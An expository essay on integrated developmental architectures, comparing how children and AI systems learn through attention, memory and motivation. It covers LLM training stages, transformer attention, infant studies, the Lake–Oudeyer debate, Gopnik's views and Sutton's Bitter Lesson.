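# Integrated developmental architectures: attention, memory and motivation as parts of one learning system

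## What attention, memory and motivation mean in children and in machines

An integrated developmental architecture is a design for a learning machine in which several mechanisms, such as attention, memory and motivation, run together and affect one another, roughly as they do in a child. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and developmental psychology work on such designs because children learn in a way that current AI systems do not. A toddler given an unfamiliar toy, such as a box with a lever that switches on a light, looks it over and pulls at whatever sticks out. She watches an older child press the lever and tries the same, asks what it does, and the next morning goes straight for the lever. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, use a similar scene to describe how a child learns by acting, by observing others, by following what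 a caretaker tells her, and by pausing to imagine what else the toy might do. They are most interested in the child's ability to switch between these ways of learning without being told when.

### How engineers train a large model

A large language model learns in stages, and engineers decide where each stage begins and ends. The first and by far the largest is pretraining. It uses self-supervised learning, which means training a network to predict hidden or future parts of its own input. For text, the network sees a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The passage itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Dupoux and colleagues write the general objective like this:

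$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\,x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is one sample from the data $\mathcal{D}$. A rule chosen by the engineers splits it into $x_{\text{in}}$, the part given to the network as input, and $x_{\text{tar}}$, the target it has to predict. The network is $f_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over samples, and $\arg\min$ picks the weights $\theta^*$ that make this average smallest. In a language model, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

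Pretraining produces a base model that has absorbed a great deal about the world but can only continue a text. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, points out that the model has no explicit notion of a question or an answer at this stage. Engineers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a much smaller, curated set of good responses. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as drawing out and formatting the model's existing abilities more than adding new ones.

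The last stage is reinforcement learning: learning which actions bring the most reward by trying them. The quantity to maximise is the discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, the learner's rule for choosing actions; $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$; $a_t$ is the action the learner takes there; $r_t$, short for $r(s_t,a_t)$, is the reward for taking that action in that state; and $T$ is the last step that counts. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards worth less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average, this time over the many ways an episode might go. For a language model the policy is the model itself and each action is a token, though developers commonly give one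 reward for the whole answer. According to *Controllable AI*, that reward encodes either human preferences or something a machine can check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests.

In practice, training involves more manual work than the three stages suggest, because people identify what the model lacks and choose what to train it on next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes pretraining on web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, about 22 trillion tokens for some of the models, followed by four stages of "mid-training". When tests exposed remaining gaps, such as tool formats the model had not seen, the developers ran one more round of fine-tuning on demonstrations that targeted those gaps. Some small models got stuck repeating themselves, so the team collected examples of the loops and trained the models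 to avoid them.

After that the developers normally freeze the weights and release the model. Dupoux and colleagues write that models in use "learn essentially nothing", and that the field has outsourced learning to human experts. In machine learning, a system usually finishes building a model of the world before fine-tuning starts. Gros thinks it conceivable that a brain does both at once, and suggests that neuroscientists test this.

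### Two things called attention

In psychology, selective attention means choosing which part of the available input to process. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the core of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In one demonstration of these limits, a volunteer keeps her eyes on the centre of a screen while an experimenter cues a spot off to one side, then flashes a faint striped patch whose tilt she has to report. She does worse when the patch appears somewhere other than the cued spot. Her eyes have not moved, so her worse performance must come from how her brain divided its processing.

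Babies cannot follow task instructions, so developmental psychologists mostly measure where they look and for how long. Hunter, Kızıldere and colleagues (2025) review the past 25 years of this work in *What have we learned about infant visual attention*. Over the first year, strong contrast and movement attract a baby's gaze somewhat less, while familiarity and meaning attract it more. Researchers once described this as a shift from reflexive to goal-directed attention, but the reviewers think the two are hard to separate. In one study they cite, babies of 6 and 11 months saw arrays of everyday objects that included one face. The most eye-catching object drew their gaze more often when the face was of another race than when it was of their own, so the race of the face altered the effect of visual salience. Most of this research has involved Western middle-class infants, and the reviewers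 warn against assuming that its findings hold everywhere.

Transformer attention is a neural network operation that weights earlier tokens when computing the next representation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the transformer around this operation, and large language models still mostly use that design. For each token, the network computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To score each token available to it, the network multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in each key, which stops the scores from growing too large.

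Suppose a network is processing "it" in "The child shook the rattle until it" and, ignoring the other words, "rattle" scores 2, "child" scores 1 and "shook" scores 0. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. It raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new representation of "it" is 0.67 times the value of "rattle", plus 0.24 times the value of "child", plus 0.09 times the value of "shook", so it draws mostly on "rattle". The network learns the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values during training, without a programmed rule about pronouns. The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in every attention layer.

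When people say that today's networks already have attention, they mean the weighted sum, which resembles a child's attention less than the name suggests. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so even "shook" gets some weight, whereas a child bent over the lever misses what happens behind her. Lindsay finds that this kind of attention has less in common with biological attention than the kind used in earlier translation networks, because it has no obvious top-down signal that reflects what the system currently needs. She thinks its closest parallel in psychology is priming, as when the word "hospital" makes people quicker to recognise "doctor". *Brain-AI convergence*, a more recent review, is more favourable to the comparison. Neuroscientists have long looked for a single stage at which the brain selects what to process, but have struggled to locate it. A transformer applies attention at every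 layer, and it is an open hypothesis that the neocortex does too, which would explain why the stage of selection seems to move with the task.

### Where a person and a network keep things

Working memory holds information briefly for use in the current task, such as which way the lever just moved. Episodic memory stores particular past experiences that can be recalled or replayed, such as yesterday's surprise when the light came on. A language model stores information in three places, none of which is an exact counterpart to either kind of memory.

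A model's weights hold the vocabulary, facts and habits of reasoning it acquired in training, mostly with no trace of the occasion on which it picked them up, so they are closer to general knowledge than to memory of an event. The context window is the stretch of text the model can take in at once, including the conversation so far. As a transformer processes this text, its attention layers store keys and values for the tokens already seen, and the system discards this store when the run ends, as *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) explains. Gros sees an aspect of working memory here. The likeness is limited because a person can keep only a few items in mind, while a context window can hold a long document word for word. Developers can also attach an outside store, which is a set of files or a database. Software searches it and pastes what it finds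 into the context. This store comes nearest to episodic memory because it can keep a dated record of what happened, but reading from it doesn't change the weights.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) shows that transformer attention is a form of memory retrieval. It compares keys to a book's index, which only helps a reader find the right page, and values to the book's text. The paper proposes that the brain has the same division, with something like the index in the medial temporal lobe and the content in the neocortex, and that people forget mainly because they fail to find what they have stored.

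Human attention also acts earlier, by affecting what gets stored. Lindsay describes an experiment in which people watched a stream of red and green shapes and looked for repeats in one colour. Unknown to them, certain shapes tended to appear together in groups of three. Afterwards, these triplets looked more familiar to them than random ones, but only in the colour they had attended to. Results like this are why psychologists have called attention the gateway to working memory. *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* starts from two findings that complicate this view: adults sometimes fail to keep even what they have fully attended to, and children often do better than adults with information that the task does not require.

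### Reward from outside and from within

The discounted return does not specify where the reward $r$ comes from. In most applications it comes from outside the learner, such as points in a game, a rater's preference or a passed test. Intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity, is a drive to act that comes from the learner's own state. Dupoux and colleagues list curiosity, novelty and empowerment (roughly, how much the agent can influence what happens next) as rewards that a machine can generate internally.

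Developmental roboticists have closely studied one candidate, learning progress, the rate at which a learner's errors on an activity are falling. Suppose a child's predictions about the lever are wrong half the time at first and only one time in ten five minutes later. Her learning progress is high. It is zero on a toy she has already mastered, because she no longer makes errors, and on the flicker of an untuned television, because her guesses never improve. A machine given a bonus for learning progress would leave both alone and stay with the lever. An engineer still has to write the rule that computes the bonus, which usually enters the same formula as any other reward. The drive is the machine's own only in the sense that its size depends on what the machine has learned so far.

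### Autonomous development

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that one might build a "child machine" and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. A more detailed plan came half a century later. In April 2000 about 30 researchers from neuroscience, developmental psychology, robotics and machine intelligence met at Michigan State University, and that October a group of them sent a white paper, *Computational Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2000), to American funding agencies. It defines autonomous mental development as the process by which a "brain-like machine, natural or artificial" develops mental skills through its own activity, guided by a built-in developmental program and using its own sensors and effectors (the parts with which it acts on its surroundings).

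The developmental approach was proposed as an alternative to the usual way of building intelligent machines, in which an engineer starts with a task, designs a representation for it and writes a program around that representation. If the machine learns, it only tunes what the engineer laid out. Under the developmental approach, the engineer designs a body and a general program and switches the robot on, and people then raise it by interacting with it. Weng (2003) expresses the difference in symbols in *Autonomous Mental Development*. The manual method produces a machine $A = H(E_c, T)$, where a human designer $H$ works from the conditions $E_c$ the machine will meet and the task $T$. The developmental method produces a newborn machine $A(0) = H(E_c)$, without $T$ because nobody knows the task yet.

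When researchers routed the nerves from young ferrets' eyes into the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that region came to resemble visual cortex, and the animals learned to do visual tasks with it. In their white paper, Weng and colleagues take this as one sign that a few general principles of development serve many abilities. They asked for $70 million over five years to look for those principles.

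Developmental robotics took much of its programme from this proposal. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, by Weng, McClelland and colleagues, presented it in *Science* in January 2001, with two early robots, SAIL and Darwin V, as examples. By 2009 the field had its own journal, and its researchers were building theories of infant development into robots, as much to test the theories as to improve the robots.

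For today's argument, autonomous development can be defined loosely as learning a growing set of skills over a lifetime without an engineer setting each task, dataset and reward. The white paper's definition was stricter and excluded any neural network that learns only from data that people have edited and supplied offline. By that definition a pretrained language model does not develop, however much it has learned. But it does fairly well on another of the white paper's tests, because it can do many things its designers did not have in mind when they wrote its training program. The ferret experiments could also support either side, because auditory cortex that learns to process vision seems to be evidence for one general learning method.

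Oudeyer (2017), in *Autonomous development and learning in artificial intelligence and robotics*, argues that human learning arises from the interaction of systems such as attention, memory and motivation with one another, with a body and with other people. Critics can reply that evolution needed those parts but an engineer with enough data may not. Training ordinary networks also relies on a kind of coupling, in which the state of each process affects how the other develops. Gros notes that when engineers train the components of a large model separately, each component develops its own internal language, so the engineers have to train them together. Does a machine need attention, memory and motivation designed to work together in order to learn like a person, or will their cooperation emerge from general training on a large enough scale?

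## The case that human learning comes from interacting systems

Oudeyer made his argument in one of 27 commentaries that the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed in 2017 on *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard. They thought that the neural networks of the day often solved problems differently from people, and they set out to list what a machine would need to learn as people do.

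### What a learner has to start with

Lake's group contrasts two accounts of learning. In one, a learner finds patterns in data and recognises new cases by matching them to those patterns. In the other, a learner builds a model of how the world works and uses it to explain events, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. For example, a network trained on thousands of videos of the toy box may learn that its light comes on after someone presses the lever. A child with a causal model of the box can also work out that pressing the lever will do nothing once the battery is gone, even if she has never seen the box without one.

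According to Lake and colleagues, children can build such models from very little data because they already have some "start-up software", which includes intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Intuitive physics leads babies to expect objects to keep existing, to be solid and to hold together as they move, so they don't have to relearn this for each new toy. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Children also reuse what they know. They build new ideas from parts they already have, which is called compositionality, as when a child who understands wheels and levers makes sense of a toy that combines them. They also learn a new task faster when they have experience with related ones, which is called learning-to-learn.

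The start-up software matters because it is present early, whether or not it is innate. Children have it before they meet harder tasks, and later learning is likely to build on it. An engineer could build the equivalent into a network, or the network could learn it from related tasks.

The best argument for this view starts from how little evidence a child has. A few observations always fit many explanations, so something must narrow them down. A child who watches a stranger play an unfamiliar video game for a minute sees coloured shapes moving, and countless rules could produce those movements. If the child assumes that one of the shapes is somebody trying to get something, the child can infer which objects are good and which are bad. The reinforcement learning programs of 2015 had only the pixels and the score, and had to learn the rest by playing.

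Experiments on where babies look suggest that they hold assumptions of this sort. Raz and Saxe (2020), in *Learning in Infancy Is Active, Endogenously Motivated*, describe a classic one by Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues. Babies first watched a rotating screen until its movement was familiar. The experimenters then changed whether an obstacle stood in its way, so that the familiar movement no longer made physical sense and a new one did. Babies looked longer at the familiar movement, although a simple preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the new one. Hundreds of later experiments have also found that babies look longer at events that violate their predictions.

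The babies in the early screen experiments were about five months old and had already had months to watch objects, so the result shows early knowledge but not where it came from. A preference for faces comes closer to answering that question, because it appears within hours of birth, when babies have had hardly any time to learn it. At that age, they look more at an oval with two eyes above a mouth than at other shapes of equal novelty, contrast and complexity.

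### Oudeyer's reply

Oudeyer accepted most of it. He agreed that people learn causal models from very little data, and that compositional representations and prior knowledge of physics and psychology help them to do it. But a child equipped with all of that would still have to decide what to do with her morning, and Lake's group had said too little about how she decides. His argument goes roughly like this:

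1. For every new task, engineers have to specify what a deep learning system should optimise, and the system then learns offline from a large database.
2. Children choose many of their own goals. Curiosity and contact with other people guide which skills they practise, and each skill builds on earlier ones, in a particular order and with a particular timing.
3. Children learn by acting with a physical body, under tight limits on energy, time and computation, and the mechanics of the body themselves guide what they learn.
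4. Deep learning concentrates on inference and optimisation. Both are essential to human learning, but developmental research suggests that learning happens through dynamic interaction among inference, memory, attention, motivation, low-level loops between sensing and moving, the body and social contact.
5. Researchers in developmental robotics have already modelled several of the missing mechanisms and used them on difficult problems.

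*Conclusion.* Integrating those mechanisms with deep learning is a promising way to bring machines closer to human learning.

Oudeyer concludes cautiously that integration "opens stimulating perspectives", although earlier in the commentary he calls the missing mechanisms "bound to play a central role" in AI. He grants that deep learning had already adopted attention and memory, and that some reinforcement learning programs used a form of curiosity when rewards were rare. But he thought nobody had built a deep learning system that combined curiosity with social learning, or one that used curiosity to choose the learner's problems and strategies.

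The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which the commentary supports by appealing to decades of developmental research. Mechanical legs illustrate the third. Engineers have built legs with human proportions that walk down a gentle slope with a human-like gait and no computer, so there is no program that could explain the gait.

Güss and Dörner (2017) made a similar complaint in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*, arguing that the real strength of human intelligence lies in the interaction of motivation, emotion and cognition.

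In *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2017) agreed that the ingredients commentators had proposed adding were important "in the long run", and discussed how to incorporate them. Most of their response dealt with three other disputes: how much knowledge is innate, whether children have coherent theories or only fragments of them, and whether the mind's representations are symbolic. All three concern the origin and form of knowledge. They treated the question of what makes a child want to use her knowledge, or get more of it, as less urgent.

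The two sides were closer than this suggests, because Lake's group also described interacting systems. The original article describes how people combine slow planning, which uses a model of the task, with fast habits, which do not. Planning and habit compete and cooperate, and another process supervises them. Both sides therefore thought that human learning involves several mechanisms that affect one another, but they disagreed over which mechanisms to include and how soon to include them.

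### A weak reading and a strong one

Whether an engineer can add the extra ingredients later depends on what "interaction" means. On a weak reading, each ingredient, such as curiosity or a teacher, helps the learner learn more, and an engineer can add them one at a time. On a strong reading, the order and speed of development result from the interaction, and no part specifies them. The child then has no internal timetable that puts reaching before pointing and pointing before words, so an engineer would not find one by studying each part alone.

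The reply that these things are important in the long run is reasonable if the weak reading is right, because an engineer can then build the causal models now and add motivation in a later version. If the strong reading is right, motivation affects which experiences a learner has, and so which causal models she builds. A machine given curiosity only at the end would then have developed differently from one that had it from the start.

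An intermediate possibility, that the parts of the system make each other more useful, is easy to measure. Suppose a robot learns 10 skills in a month with neither curiosity nor a human teacher, 14 with curiosity alone, and 16 with a teacher alone. If the two contributions simply add up, a robot with both should learn 20. If it learns 35, they are making each other more useful. Researchers look for such effects with ablations, in which they remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. But even a result of 35 would not establish the strong reading, which is also about the order and timing of the skills.

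Oudeyer leans towards the strong reading when he discusses simulations. In some of these, a simulated learner follows its own learning progress, and its skills appear in an order and with a timing that resemble children's development in some basic respects, although nobody programmed a sequence of stages. In one, the learner explored a model of the vocal tract, and its curiosity and the physics of the tract together produced something like the course of early infant babbling. These simulations are proof that stages can arise without a timetable, but not that babies' stages do, since a timetable in the genes might produce the same sequence.

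### The older theory behind the strong reading

The strong version of this claim is much older than deep learning. The developmental psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith developed it as dynamic systems theory, most fully in a 1994 book. Smith later wrote with Oudeyer about curiosity and development.

The theory treats a child's behaviour as a pattern that forms through continuous interaction among biological, psychological and environmental factors. *Resources for developmental ecological psychology*, an editorial, describes development in this theory as a series of shifts and phase transitions, roughly as water turns to ice when its temperature crosses a threshold. The central concept is self-organisation, in which order appears without a central controller or an existing program. *Developmental and dynamic systems* illustrates it with a flock of birds, in which each bird follows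 a few simple rules about its neighbours and there is no leader. Such interactions are often nonlinear, so a small change can have a large effect or none, depending on the rest of the system and its history. *A Dynamic Systems Framework for Gender/Sex Development* lists other key ideas, including embodiment, continuity in time and dynamic stability, which concerns why a pattern of behaviour persists for a while and then gives way to another.

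Thelen's work on newborn stepping applies the theory to a particular case. Newborns held upright with their feet on a table make movements that look like walking. They usually stop after about two months and don't step again until much later in their first year. The standard explanation was that the maturing brain suppresses a reflex. Thelen noticed that babies of that age still kick with much the same movement when they lie on their backs, and that their legs are gaining weight faster than strength. She and her colleagues found that babies stepped less with small weights on their legs and more with their legs under water. If Thelen's explanation is right, leg weight, muscle strength and gravity together determine when stepping disappears, and none of them sets the timing alone.

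The theory is best suited to walking and reaching, where experimenters can measure physical quantities such as the weight of a leg more directly than they could measure curiosity. Researchers have since applied it to language, identity and relationships between teachers and pupils, where the interacting quantities are harder to measure and there is less agreement on what they are.

### What babies choose, and what their brains do meanwhile

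Many researchers used to believe, roughly, that attention, memory and motivation develop one after another, with motivation and control arriving last, which would give them little chance to shape one another in the first year. In the account that Raz and Saxe criticise, a baby first takes in simple sensations, then learns statistical regularities from whatever she happens to see and hear, and only begins to pursue goals in childhood. Brain development seemed to fit this account, because the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that adults need for planning and holding things in mind, matures slowly. Some researchers compared infancy to the pretraining of a neural network, with a long phase of passive exposure before active learning starts.

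The comparison fails in one respect, because babies choose part of their own training data. They control their gaze from the first hours after birth, and they look away from a picture once they have learned it, sooner if it is simple. In a 2015 experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-olds saw an object do something impossible, such as roll through a solid wall, or something ordinary, such as stop at the wall. The experimenters then taught them a sound that went with the object. The babies learned the sound only when the object had surprised them. When they were given the object to play with, they tested what was odd about it, banging it on the table if it had passed through a wall and often dropping it if it had floated. In a later experiment by Jasmin Perez and Feigenson, babies lost their special interest in the object after seeing a hole in the wall that explained how it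 got through.

This result combines the two positions of 2017. An object that passes through a wall can surprise a baby only if she already expects objects to be solid, which is intuitive physics. Her surprise then directs her attention, which improves her memory for an unrelated fact about the object, and she uses her hands to collect more evidence. Raz and Saxe think their account fits with innate knowledge of objects and agents, and call the account a form of nativism. They propose that infants are born knowing "not what to learn, but how", and place the innate part mainly in the baby's motives.

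Raz and Saxe also find social motives alongside curiosity. Babies prefer faces that look at them to faces that look away, and people who respond to them to a recording of the same people. They time their smiles to get smiles back. Raz and Saxe argue that babies want relationships as well as information, and that a machine whose only objective is curiosity has no counterpart to the desire for relationships. Having both motives could produce effects that neither would have alone. A baby who watches faces because she wants company also gets a lot of data about speech, so she may learn language partly as a by-product. This remains a proposal, and the review leaves open how infants settle conflicts between motives and whether a single general objective might explain them all. If one objective did, the case for several interacting motives would be much weaker.

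The brain evidence is more tentative. Researchers can estimate activity near the surface of a baby's brain by shining near-infrared light through the scalp and measuring changes in blood oxygen. In sleeping 3-month-olds, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the sides, fell as a sound became familiar and rose again for a new one. It also rose when a sound broke a pattern the babies had learned. In 8-month-olds, the right lateral prefrontal cortex became more active when a speaker unexpectedly switched from one set of names for objects to another, especially in babies whose looking showed that they had noticed. The medial prefrontal cortex, towards the middle, responds to social events. In 7-month-olds playing peek-a-boo, it was most active when the adult looked at them and made sounds meant for them, and less active when she looked away.

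Raz and Saxe conclude that the infant prefrontal cortex already does a version of its adult job, with a division between information and social life. That seems right, but the evidence is limited. A sleeping baby isn't choosing what to attend to, so her brain's response to an odd sound shows that it detects surprise, not that the prefrontal cortex steers her attention. Most of the other infant findings are correlations too, and Raz and Saxe say only that the lateral region is "plausibly" the mechanism behind babies' search for information. The infant version is also slower than the adult one. One electrical brain response that comes about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus in adults takes about 900 at five months and 750 at one year.

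Raz and Saxe's boldest suggestion is that the prefrontal cortex also shapes sensory regions directly, by sending signals back to them. In adults blind from birth, a region that responds to faces in sighted people also responds to faces, though they have never seen one. Their early visual areas, which receive no input from the eyes, take on language and mathematics. Raz and Saxe think signals from the prefrontal cortex could help to explain both results, and there is some evidence that such signals reach sensory regions in infants. If they are right, motives influence what sensory areas learn even when the input from outside stays the same. That would be a strong form of interaction between parts that, in the older account, develop years apart.

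Memory was the other part that researchers expected to develop late, but the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events, seems to work earlier than many of them thought. In 2021 Nick Turk-Browne's group at Yale reported hippocampal activity in babies as young as three months during statistical learning, the picking up of patterns. Adults remember almost nothing from their first years, and many researchers had supposed that the hippocampus hardly worked before the age of four or five. The group scanned babies while they were awake, which is difficult because they wriggle, cry and fall asleep. The Transmitter's *What infant fMRI is revealing about the developing mind* describes how the group let each baby bring a favourite toy and switched tasks to suit the baby's mood.

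In a later experiment, Tristan Yates and Turk-Browne showed babies a series of pictures for two seconds each, then paired an old picture with a new one and recorded which the babies looked at more. A baby's hippocampus had been more active when she first saw the pictures she later recognised than when she first saw those she seemed to forget. The difference was clearer between 12 and 24 months than between 4 and 9 months. So one-year-olds do store particular experiences, and adults may not remember their early years because they cannot retrieve the memories. Gershman and colleagues explain ordinary forgetting in much the same way.

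By the end of the first year, a baby has a working memory for patterns, some memory for events, and motives that direct her attention. These parts overlap in time, as the interaction argument requires, but the overlap does not show that they interact. In monkeys, the hippocampal pathway for pattern learning matures before the pathway for particular memories. If human babies have the same sequence, at least this part of the developmental order could come from the growth of a single structure, contrary to the strong reading. Experience might also affect how fast each pathway grows, but that would have to be shown.

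### What children do and AI does not

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent much of her career studying children as explorers, and her comparison of children with AI centers on exploration. Her July essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), published in a Microsoft AI magazine, makes the comparison through three stories. One is about a golem, another is the folktale of stone soup, and the third imagines a digital child.

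She had used two of the stories in a talk in Los Angeles, which the John Templeton Foundation reported. She rejects the idea that AI is becoming an independent mind, represented by the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. She prefers the folktale in which travellers promise to make soup from stones and the villagers, one by one, add the carrots, onions and chicken. In her view, a large language model is like that soup. Its richness comes from what millions of people wrote and from the people who rate and correct its answers, so it belongs with writing, printing and libraries as a technology for passing on culture. Children can also imitate, but they are just as good at finding out something new. She said four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new, while grownups are "not so good" and large models are "terrible."

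Not every new discovery requires exploring the outside world, since a model can find a new proof without doing so. But the four-year-olds in Alison Gopnik's research learn by trying things. *Alison Gopnik on why AI is no match for a 4-year-old*, a podcast episode, gives the example of a new toy with no obvious use. Children often work out how it operates better than high-achieving college students do. *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*, UCTV's summary of another of her talks, relates this to a trade-off familiar in computer science between exploring and exploiting (setting a goal and acting to reach it). Being good at one can make a learner worse at the other, so Gopnik doubts that there is a single all-purpose intelligence that adults have more of than children.

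At the Los Angeles event, someone asked Gopnik what would change her mind about current systems. She said it would take a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does. That is a fair test because a machine could pass it. It also requires two of Oudeyer's ingredients to work as a loop, in which the learner's beliefs affect what she tries next and the results change her beliefs. The test leaves open whether the loop needs a human-like body or a wish for company. A system that explored for itself without either would satisfy Gopnik without using much of Oudeyer's list.

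### Does "everything interacts" predict anything?

Critics of the strong reading have long complained that it is empty. *Parental Perspectives and Infant Motor Development* records the criticism that dynamic systems theory is vague about what a system is and does not specify the causes of developmental change, which makes it hard to predict anything. For example, the theory holds that parents and their child influence each other continuously, but it does not explain what the parents believe or want, or why they behave as they do. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* calls it a "mantra" of the field that nature and nurture interact in complex ways. Researchers who disagree about almost everything else can accept that statement, so it can hardly decide between their theories.

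This complaint is correct about the slogan. Oudeyer's list of seven interacting systems does not specify which systems affect which, how strongly, or when, so taken alone it is compatible with any experimental result.

Defenders can answer that the slogan was never meant to explain anything by itself. Thelen's explanation of stepping predicted that babies would step in water, and they might not have. Stahl and Feigenson's experiment could have found that surprise made no difference to learning. Researchers have also written models in which attention and memory change each other moment by moment, and the strength of the coupling is a number that can be set to zero. Each of these involves a claim about two or three named parts. The theory as a whole is then a research strategy, worth following if such claims keep turning out right. A psychologist can accept several of them without believing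 that everything in a child affects everything else. I would judge the strong reading the same way, by the evidence for each coupling.

### Do machines need what children use?

A machine may not need to learn as a child does. Lake and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, quoting a well-known AI textbook's point that the Wright brothers and others succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They call AI research that ignores human cognition perfectly reasonable, and say that their article has little to do with such research.

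The objection weakens Oudeyer's argument more, because he draws a conclusion about machines from premises about children. That step requires the goal to be autonomous development from experience as limited as a child's. If an engineer wants only a program that writes good code, the premises could all be true and the conclusion still wouldn't follow. Some of the premises also describe constraints that don't apply to a data centre. A child has to choose what to look at partly because she has one pair of eyes, little energy and a few waking hours. A company that can buy more computers may prefer to process everything.

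One reply is that the constraints return in some applications. A household robot has one body and a limited battery, and breaks things when it makes mistakes, so it can't practise a task millions of times in somebody's kitchen. A second reply is that the flight analogy doesn't settle whether the interaction among motivation, attention and memory is more like lift, which birds and aeroplanes both need, or like feathers, which only birds need. The interaction might be a general requirement for any learner that has to find its own way, or it might be a peculiarity of animals with limited resources. Studies of children can't distinguish these possibilities, because every child is such an animal. Answering the question requires building machines with and without the interaction.

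Lake and colleagues had a more practical defence. They argued that it made sense to study human solutions as long as people were better than machines at difficult problems, such as speech recognition, language understanding and learning new concepts. Those were reasonable examples in 2016, but engineers have since built language models that do much of this, without giving them start-up software, a body or any control over what they learn.

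## The case that general methods and scale are enough

Engineers built those models from a general learning method and a great deal of text and computation. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped to found reinforcement learning, had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that lasting progress in AI usually comes about this way. Many AI researchers treat his short essay as the classic statement of the view that machines don't need designs copied from human minds.

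Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. During a single research project, the amount of computation a team can afford hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build human knowledge into it. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten. By then a method that can use the extra computation has overtaken one that depends on its designers' knowledge. Sutton thinks two methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, can use more computation without any obvious limit.

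In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go had a similar history about 20 years later, when programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves and combined this with search. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, and later got much better results by letting neural networks learn what to look for.

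Sutton chose these cases, and all of them still used some human knowledge. The makers of the 1997 chess program wrote its rules for scoring positions with help from grandmasters. The vision networks that Sutton praises use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image and so assumes that a cup looks the same wherever it stands. These cases support using less built-in knowledge and more computation, but they don't show that a learner can start with no built-in knowledge.

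The essay's second point, which bears more directly on children, is Sutton's view that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. He thinks engineers should stop looking for simple ways to represent "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things. This comes close to directly rejecting the start-up software that Lake's group proposed, since objects belong to intuitive physics and agents to intuitive psychology. It is less clearly a rejection of Oudeyer's list, because curiosity and memory are more like methods of discovery than things to be discovered. But Sutton also warns against building in "how we think we think", so a designer who takes curiosity from studies of babies would have to show that it helps learners in general and isn't just a fact about people.

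Developers of large models and Sutton both defend general methods against designs from psychology, but they disagree about language models. The developers think pretraining and reinforcement learning will produce the abilities people have, while Sutton thinks language models are the wrong route.

### Abilities that nobody built in

Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues replied to Lake's group in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, part of the same 2017 set of commentaries as Oudeyer's. One of them, the Stanford psychologist James McClelland, had also helped write the white paper on autonomous mental development. Hansen and colleagues agreed that people learn new things quickly by building on what they already know, but denied that an engineer has to supply that knowledge or decide in advance that it must consist of separate parts that combine by rules.

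Hansen and colleagues also questioned where start-up software comes from. They thought the approach of Lake's group worked on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, because the modellers could choose start-up software to fit the task. Evolution can't have supplied that software to people, because writing is a recent invention. Hansen and colleagues also pointed out that a program which builds ideas from parts has to search through the combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 possible parts and five places to put them, there are 3.2 million. That may be manageable for characters, but most things a child learns are much more open-ended.

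They proposed instead that a network acquire its prior knowledge by learning many related tasks. Someone learning chess finds out who won, but she also predicts her opponent's moves, hears a teacher explain a tactic and enjoys capturing a piece, so she gets several kinds of feedback from one game. A network trained on all these tasks needs internal representations that work for all of them, and those representations should also help with the next task. As evidence, they cited a network that Google researchers had trained to translate between several pairs of languages, which could then translate between pairs it had not been trained on.

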